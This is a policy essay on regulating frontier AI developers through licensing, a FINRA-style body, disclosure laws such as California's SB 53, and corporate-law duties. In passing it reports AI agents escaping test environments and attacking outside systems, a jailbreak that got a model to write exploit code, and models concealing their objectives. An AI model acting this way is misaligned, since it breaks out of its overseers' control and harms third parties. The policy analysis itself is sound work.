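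Volkswagen's case suggests that board seats for workers and government are not enough to protect the public. Employee representatives held half of the seats on its supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony appointed two more members. The company still sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, until American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. Those directors were chosen to represent workers and a region with many Volkswagen jobs, not the people who breathed the exhaust, and they may not have known about the software. A public director at an AI developer would need direct access to test results and a duty to the people the model might harm.

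## The case for licensing developers like banks and utilities

A licensing law could combine industry-wide rules with corporate-purpose reform. If every frontier AI developer needed a government license, all of them would face the same requirement, and a careful one would lose less to its rivals. The government could also attach conditions on who may own the company, who may run it and what purpose it must pursue. A regulator would enforce those conditions, so the public would not have to wait for a shareholder to sue.

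Losing a license would also cost a company far more than any fine it is likely to pay. In the running example, only an expected penalty above $8 billion deterred a profit-only company from secretly breaking a common rule. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of that with its license, even a 1% chance of losing the license is an expected penalty of $10 billion, which is enough. But if the company thinks the government would almost never close a business of that size, and puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected penalty is only $1 billion.

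### How a bank gets and keeps its charter

In the United States, people who want to open a bank must get a charter from a federal or state regulator. They submit a business plan and name the proposed directors and senior managers. Regulators check those people's experience, finances and criminal records, and can reject them. Anyone who later wants to buy control of the bank goes through a similar check, which can apply to a purchase of as little as 10% of the voting shares.

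The founders must also put up capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 billion in loans and $8 billion in capital can lose 8% of its loans before depositors' money is at risk.

Once the bank opens, examiners inspect it regularly, and the largest banks have teams of examiners working on site all year. They read internal reports, grade the management as well as the finances, and tell the board what to fix. If the board doesn't act, regulators can fine the bank, remove its managers or restrict its growth. In 2018, after employees of Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance. The limit lasted seven years. This is a useful precedent for pacing because the regulator slowed a company down for bad management without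 having to prove that any particular loan was dangerous.

As a last resort, the regulator closes the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes control and usually sells the business to another bank, often over a weekend, so customers can still use their accounts.

### What a utility gives up for its protected position

An electric utility usually has the exclusive right to deliver power in its territory. In exchange, it must serve every customer there, and a state commission sets its prices to cover its operating costs and allow a return on its equipment. If the equipment is worth $10 billion and the allowed return is 9%, the utility can charge enough to earn $900 million a year above those costs. Before building a large power plant, the utility often has to convince the commission that the public needs one.

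The same bargain would end a race by removing the rivals, since a developer with a protected position could wait six months without losing a customer. Other parts of the bargain would work against restraint. A duty to serve everyone would conflict with withholding a dangerous model, or with refusing a customer, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a utility has a reason to buy too much equipment, because its return is based on the equipment it owns. An AI developer regulated the same way would profit from building more data centers.

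| Condition | Equivalent for an AI developer | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank: approval of managers and owners | Checks on executives, directors and controlling shareholders | Yes, though rejecting a famous founder would take political courage |
| Bank: resident examiners | Embedded evaluators | Yes |
| Bank: capital | Money or insurance set aside for damage | Poorly |
| Bank: closure and sale | Another company takes over the existing models | Only with advance planning |
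| Utility: permission to build | Permission before a very large training run | Yes |
| Utility: monopoly, duty to serve, set prices | One protected developer with regulated prices | Poorly |

Bank regulators also consider whether a new bank would serve its community's needs. An AI regulator could go further and require every applicant to be a public benefit corporation whose charter puts safety first, much as McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe. The Federal Reserve supervises companies that own banks as well as the banks themselves, which is a precedent for stopping Alphabet from confining its public duty to a subsidiary.

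Capital requirements fit AI developers poorly because a bank's losses fall first on the bank, while the worst AI losses would fall on outsiders. In the running example, the early release earns $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of disaster. If a profit-only developer had to set aside $100 billion for victims, the release would cost it $1 billion on average, so it would still go ahead. The reserve would have to exceed $200 billion to change the decision.

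Closing an AI developer is difficult because customers build their products on its particular models, and a rival's model may not work the same way. A license could require a plan for someone else to keep the existing models running while the regulator stopped work on new ones. Without such a plan, a developer that hospitals and banks depended on would know that the government would hesitate to close it.

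### Licensing a company and approving a model

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the airline that flies it. People who propose "licensing" AI may mean approving a model or licensing the company that develops it. To approve a model, a regulator examines that one product before its release. Licensing a company requires the regulator to examine how the company protects, tests and internally uses its models, and to keep checking for as long as the license lasts.

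A regulator that only approved releases would have had no opportunity to step in before the Hugging Face break-in, whereas one that licensed the company could have required it to run the test somewhere more secure. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and licensing the company would not stop the model's release.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides AI development into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, each of which the government could license. Microsoft might need a license for a data center, and OpenAI would then need one to train a model there and another to release it. The government could instead require a license only for release, and make it depend on how the company trained the model. This would mean less paperwork, but Smith raises the danger that someone could steal the model from a badly protected data center during training,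 and a release license would come too late to prevent that.

### From the 2023 proposals to the MONITOR Act

Altman drew attention to the idea in May 2023, when he asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies that developed models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit license applicants. To hold a license, companies would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. These conditions covered companies' conduct and did not require changes to their ownership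 or legal purpose.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives three reasons why ordinary product rules might not be enough. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers may be unable to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. The paper proposes developing safety standards, requiring developers to register and report to the government, and giving a regulator the power to enforce the standards. It presents licensing as one way to enforce them and warns about regulatory capture. A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2024 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

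None of this became law. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. In a press release distributed by Targeted News Service, he promised "much-needed oversight" of the most dangerous AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, advanced models would need approval from a new Commerce Department regulator before release, and independent organizations would do the testing.

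MONITOR and the SAFE draft differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under SAFE, a developer could release a model that met the standards unless the Commerce Secretary intervened, while under MONITOR it could not release the model until the regulator approved it. MONITOR is stricter in that respect, but it licenses the model, so a company could satisfy it without changing its purpose or its managers.

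### The restrictions of summer 2026

By then, the Trump administration had built something close to a licensing system without a statute, although the president's June 2 order had nominally left vetting voluntary. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

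The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the letter. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test.

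On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments.

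At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the White House approved releases. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the government had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Large companies had seen the rules, but Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most open-source developers had not.

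These events show that the government can take a model off the market within hours. They are poor evidence about how a licensing law would work, because the government applied no published test, gave no written reasons, and did not hold rivals to the same rule. Models that could write the same exploit stayed on sale during the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a formal process instead of case-by-case decisions.

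A court could impose a similar requirement on a single company. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida won, OpenAI would face a restriction that its competitors did not.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Google proposed an AI version in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another.

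Under the detailed proposal in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), any American company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join the body. Companies deploying open-weight models, which anyone can download, would instead answer directly to the government supervisor. The body's staff would test models, including those that only employees use, and audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A company that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Safety officers inside each company might need a personal license to sign off on tests, putting their own right to practice at risk, as some actuaries and lawyers do.

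Every rule would need approval from the supervisor, which could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's version was inadequate. Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board and require each new governor to win support from both the independent and the industry members. He expects companies to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That seems right for a rule that burdens some companies more than others, but they would all gain from weakening a rule that burdens them equally.

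FINRA's record is mixed. A review it commissioned after the financial crisis found that its examiners and their predecessors had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, but had not stopped him.

### Lighter alternatives

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government authorizes private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, which gives companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny without the threat of closure. But a company that does not fear lawsuits has little reason to join, and if it stays out, the certified companies still have a less careful rival. Victims of misuse would also lose a claim against certified developers.

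Gillian Hadfield, who worked with Askell on the cooperation model, has proposed two other approaches. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued that developers should register large models and confidentially tell the government basic facts about them. Officials would then know which companies a later rule should cover, though a registry would not itself make a developer hold back.

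Hadfield's other idea, developed with Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, is a regulatory market. The government sets a level of safety and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve it. Every developer must hire one, and a regulator can lose its license if its clients fall short. The July draft of the FRONTIER Act proposed a similar system. According to Representative Trahan's office (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would have licensed the verification organizations and had 180 days to write the rules for them. Competition might produce better and cheaper tests, but developers could also choose the most lenient regulator.

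### What bank supervision achieved and missed

Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank of a given size gets more of it in a district with few big banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses this difference to measure the effect of supervision, comparing these banks with similar ones in other districts. The closely watched banks made safer loans and suffered less in downturns, yet they grew as fast and earned as much. This is good evidence that routine supervision can reduce risk at little cost to the banks, though those banks were not racing to be first with a new technology.

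The failures in 2008 happened partly because regulators did not use powers they already had. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets, collapsed that September. A Senate investigation found that its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies in five years and had done little about them. The bank's fees provided up to 15% of the office's revenue. Banks could also choose a regulator by changing their type of charter, and the mortgage lender Countrywide had moved to the same office in 2007. Congress later abolished the office.

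Wall Street's five largest investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, had accepted SEC supervision voluntarily. The SEC ended that program less than two weeks after Lehman went bankrupt, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work."

Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 despite the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It had tripled in size in two years, to $211 billion in assets, and Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had criticized its handling of interest-rate risk and had begun drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement, but never finished it. On March 9, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank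 the next morning.

An AI regulator could repeat this mistake if its evaluators inside the company saw the danger but their superiors waited for more evidence. One answer is to decide in advance what will trigger action. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. That trigger measured the wrong thing at Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital looked healthy until the end. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make each developer specify beforehand the conditions under which it must stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they agreed. For agents that attack outside systems, the condition for stopping could be a single confirmed escape from a test environment.

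### Delay, political control and missing standards

How long reviews delay releases depends partly on the regulator's budget. If five developers each released four models a year and each review took a month, the regulator would have about two reviews under way at any time. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, or 0.4% of the revenue of one company with $50 billion in sales. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on providers of computing power.

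Unequal delay is a harder problem. If one company's review takes a month and its rival's takes four, the rival loses customers for three months, and the license recreates the competitive loss it was supposed to remove. A common deadline would help, but lawmakers must decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval lets untested models through, but if the default is refusal, officials can stop a company by doing nothing. Allowing a limited release to vetted customers, as with GPT-5.6, would be a reasonable compromise.

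Political control is the strongest objection to licensing, because a company that needs permission to operate has more to fear from a hostile president than one that risks only a fine. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He would therefore rely on the private body's board, whose members would serve staggered terms of more than four years and whom only their fellow members could remove. ARI would instead limit emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. The June 12 directive would have expired on June 15 unless officials had taken their evidence to court. Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to get around the limit.

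Regulators can abuse their power without revoking or denying a license. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun-rights group sue a former New York financial regulator. The NRA accused her of offering insurers leniency on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. An official who could delay an AI model's release might put the same kind of pressure on a developer that had refused a military contract.

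Industry can also weaken licensing requirements over time. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that this had happened in broadcasting. Licenses once required stations to promote fairness and a diversity of voices, but broadcasters persuaded the government to relax or drop many of those duties. Wheeler added that freely available models would escape a licensing system, as pirate radio stations do. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) reported such a gap in the administration's review, which did not cover open-weight models. Thomas would let American businesses deploy open-weight models only if the models had passed government tests, a rule that would work much better on companies than on individuals.

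The last objection is that nobody knows how safe is safe enough. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy, and in June 2026 the industry still had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. Agreement may take a while. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

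This objection is much stronger against approving individual models than against licensing companies. An examiner can already check who is able to copy a model's weights, whether tests run on isolated computers, and whether the board has read the results. Refusing to approve a model requires judging how much danger is too much, and until there is a standard for that, the decision will depend heavily on who makes it.

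## The case for mandatory disclosure of AI risks

A disclosure law requires every frontier developer to publish what it knows about the dangers of its models, and leaves each board to decide what to do about them. The government therefore doesn't have to judge how much danger is too much. A board that has read alarming test results may still release the model, but outsiders will know that the board had seen those results.

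Disclosure laws have been easier to pass than the stronger remedies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them for frontier developers, while the stronger federal bills are still before Congress. Disclosure rules bind all the large developers, as an industry-wide mandate would. They are also meant to change what a board wants to do without overruling it, as corporate-purpose reform is.

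### From a published fact to a delayed release

Publishing a bad test result does almost no harm to a company in itself. It leads to restraint only if someone who understands the result can do something the company cares about, and the company then responds by becoming safer.

In the running example, a profit-only company gives up $8 billion if it waits six months while its rivals carry on. It would choose to wait only if the published result would otherwise cost it more than that in lost customers, departing staff and higher insurance premiums. But if the law exposed the same fault in its rivals' models and they waited too, a threatened loss of a little over $2 billion would be enough.

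Disclosure can fail at the start because the company doesn't know the fact it would need to disclose. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents in the July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later.

A published fact may mean little to readers. If a developer reported that its agents broke out of a test environment in 3 of 1,000 runs, few people could tell whether that was alarming unless they knew how hard the environment was to escape and how rival models did in it.

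Customers have the most power over a developer, but often little reason to use it. A diner who sees a bad hygiene grade can avoid food poisoning by eating elsewhere. But a hospital that reads about agents attacking other companies' computers gains little by switching models, because the danger is mostly to others. Employees understand the disclosed results better and are expensive to replace, though many own shares that could lose value if a launch slipped. Insurers can charge more for a dangerous model, but they can't do much about a loss too large to cover. Regulators and courts can act on behalf of third parties if the law gives them grounds to.

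A disclosure law might help even if the public ignored it, because rival companies would also read the disclosures. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it harder to hold back together when progress is hidden.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the largest developers must register with the state by then. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

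Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

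According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and disclose whether outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models every three months, according to the National Law Review.

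New York's law is similar, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public will have no right to see the incident reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the fines under the law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large developers publish | A safety framework, and risk assessments for each new model | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each model |
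| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| What the public learns about incidents | Anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027 | Reports are exempt from the public-records law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle critical safety incidents | None in the act |

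SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An engineer who worked on training and noticed agents escaping might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An employee who qualifies and wins in court can get an injunction and legal fees, but SB 53 provides no damages.

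The fines are also small. A company that gained $2 billion by hiding a bad test result would lose at most $1 million of it to a single penalty. The fine matters less than whether the violation leads to something larger, such as a lawsuit or a new law.

### SB 53 in its first year

California said the Hugging Face attack in July did not count as a critical incident because it fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that an incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls can also count, but only outside testing. The attack probably fell short because it injured nobody and began in a test.

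OpenAI announced the attack itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the original bill, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If competition is what keeps developers from holding back, one would expect a company in that position to want a common rule. It might also simply want its competitors to face the same cost and delays.

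The clearest allegation of a violation came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for three releases between June and September. OpenAI had instead used an older framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

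The Midas Project could find the gap by comparing public documents, so publication let an outsider check on a developer. If the state fined OpenAI the maximum for each of three violations, the total would be $3 million, about half an hour's revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales.

OpenAI did change its conduct in one respect. In August it paused some internal work on its model Astra, which had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, until the company had stronger security. A published safety framework may have made that pause harder to avoid. But the Hugging Face attack had just embarrassed OpenAI, so it's impossible to say how much the framework mattered.

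In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. If these allegations are true, SB 53 had left the public, and perhaps the state, with very incomplete information.

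Four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month. Private parties can't sue under SB 53, so the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on an older statute. The complaint takes its facts from news reports of AI agents getting into an Australian government health database and trying to hack a university library. The groups may lack standing, because the statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

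### Promises without a minimum

SB 53 makes a company follow its own safety framework, but "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a developer could publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The developer could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version. SB 53 would not require it to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use.

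The law may even discourage developers from making precise promises. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct against the company's three tiers, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise merely to take appropriate measures.

Supporters of starting with transparency reply that legislators don't yet know what minimum to set. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy but late ones leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

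The July attack partly supports this argument, since legislators afterward knew of a specific gap in the law, though they learned of it from an announcement that SB 53 had not required. The state's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, which is slow for an industry that releases several models a year.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step and objects mainly to making it the federal standard, because Congress would find it harder to update than a state legislature would. Singer and colleagues want stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports. California has begun to add verification. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), two laws signed in September set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and create a registry of auditors, who don't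 have to register until 2029. CSIS reports that Illinois has gone further by making third-party evaluation compulsory.

### Telling investors and telling everyone else

Anthropic wrote its longest public account of its risks for investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, and Anthropic published its own on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder for Anthropic to measure. It also says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

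Securities law helps explain this candour. If a prospectus leaves out an important risk and the shares fall, people who bought them in the offering can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Such a suit could cost a large company billions of dollars, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Companies have little to lose by including an unnecessary warning, so they list everything, and readers can't easily tell which dangers worry the managers most.

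Investors also need to know only what a danger could cost the company. In the running example, the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, so an honest prospectus would show that the early release was worth $1.5 billion to shareholders on average. Understanding the prospectus better would make them want the release more.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, similarly complains that the prospectus treats harm to other people as a possible cost to Anthropic. It even warns that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to everyone else, based on a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. The statement would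 disclose, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

A public statement would reach the right audience, but leaving something out would be as dangerous as it is in a prospectus only if outsiders had a right to sue or a regulator acting for them. Some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on an algorithm, would also be hard for one developer to report on. A short account of the next model's dangers would matter more to a board deciding whether to wait six months.

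Even so, investor disclosure can protect people who are not investors. Since 2010, mine owners listed on American stock exchanges have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the same records were already on a government website. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines that the rule did not cover. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. The companies seem to have accepted slightly slower work in return for safety, a modest form of restraint. Unlike Anthropic's general warnings, their reports contained counts of violations found by government inspectors.

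### What disclosure did in other fields

The best-known precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made American factories report their annual releases of some 300 toxic chemicals. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that 436 listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

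Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but the inventory can't be credited with all of the decline. Every large factory had to report, so there was no comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The factories also estimated their own releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the reported reductions.

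A rule on drinking water provides a cleaner test because it treated large and small utilities differently. From the late 1990s, large utilities had to mail customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations by 30% to 44%. Households can't usually choose another water company, so the utilities were probably worried about complaints and political pressure. Those complaints had force because the law already limited contamination and the report showed customers when their utility had broken the limits.

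The success of a disclosure rule is easy to overstate, as restaurant grades show. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores improved, A-grade restaurants' revenue rose by 5.7%, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced the fall in admissions to a salmonella outbreak that had hit Southern California before grading began. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The grades changed how restaurants performed in inspections, but it is not clear that they made diners healthier.

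Disclosure made some heart patients worse off in New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing death rates for bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients there with patients in other states between 1987 and 1994. It found that surgeons shifted toward healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients fared worse. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. The published rates were adjusted for how sick the patients were, but surgeons could still improve their figures by turning away the riskiest cases.

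Disclosure seems to change conduct when it gives a comparable number to someone whose reaction the company fears, and when the company can't more easily improve the number without changing its conduct. SB 53 provides few such numbers, because each developer chooses its own tests and risk categories. Requiring every developer to publish its confirmed escapes would help, but it could also reproduce the surgeons' problem. OpenAI's reported total of more than 80 losses of control looks bad, but a rival that monitored its agents less closely might report none. The easiest way for a developer to lower its total would be to stop monitoring. Outside evaluators could run the same tests on every model, but someone would have to choose those tests and make developers submit to them, which a disclosure requirement alone doesn't provide for.

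## Does corporate law now prevent boards from choosing restraint?

A board that publishes an alarming test result still has to decide whether to release the model. Changing the company's purpose would free directors to delay release for the public's sake only if corporate law now forbids them to do so. The dispute is about ordinary corporations, since directors of a public benefit corporation may already weigh the public's interests. Most of the leading cases come from Delaware, where Alphabet and many other large companies are incorporated.

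### The case that directors must serve shareholders

The most famous case is an older one, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). In 1916 Ford Motor had nearly $54 million in cash. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, stopped its special dividends and planned to spend heavily on expansion while cutting the price of cars. He said the company had made too much money and he wanted workers and customers to share the benefits. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares and had started a rival car company, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court made Ford Motor pay a dividend of about $19 million. Kawaguchi notes that lawyers still widely cite the decision for its statement that a business exists "primarily for the profit of stockholders".

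The closest modern equivalent concerns craigslist, a website that runs most classified advertisements free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the shares and wanted the site to remain a public service even after they died. The online marketplace eBay bought 28.4% of the company and then launched a competing site. In response, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes the holding of anyone who acquires too large a block of shares. They argued the plan would protect craigslist's culture from a future owner who wanted to make more money from the site.

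In *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the plan. The judge admired the two men's wish to serve the public but held that they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders, because they had chosen to operate as a for-profit company and had taken eBay's money.

The duty is strictest when a company is for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the sale of a company becomes inevitable, its directors must seek the best price for the shareholders. Suppose one cash bidder for an AI developer would keep its safety team, and another would dismiss the team but pay $5 billion more. If both bids are equally likely to go through, the directors of an ordinary Delaware company can't accept the lower one for the sake of public safety.

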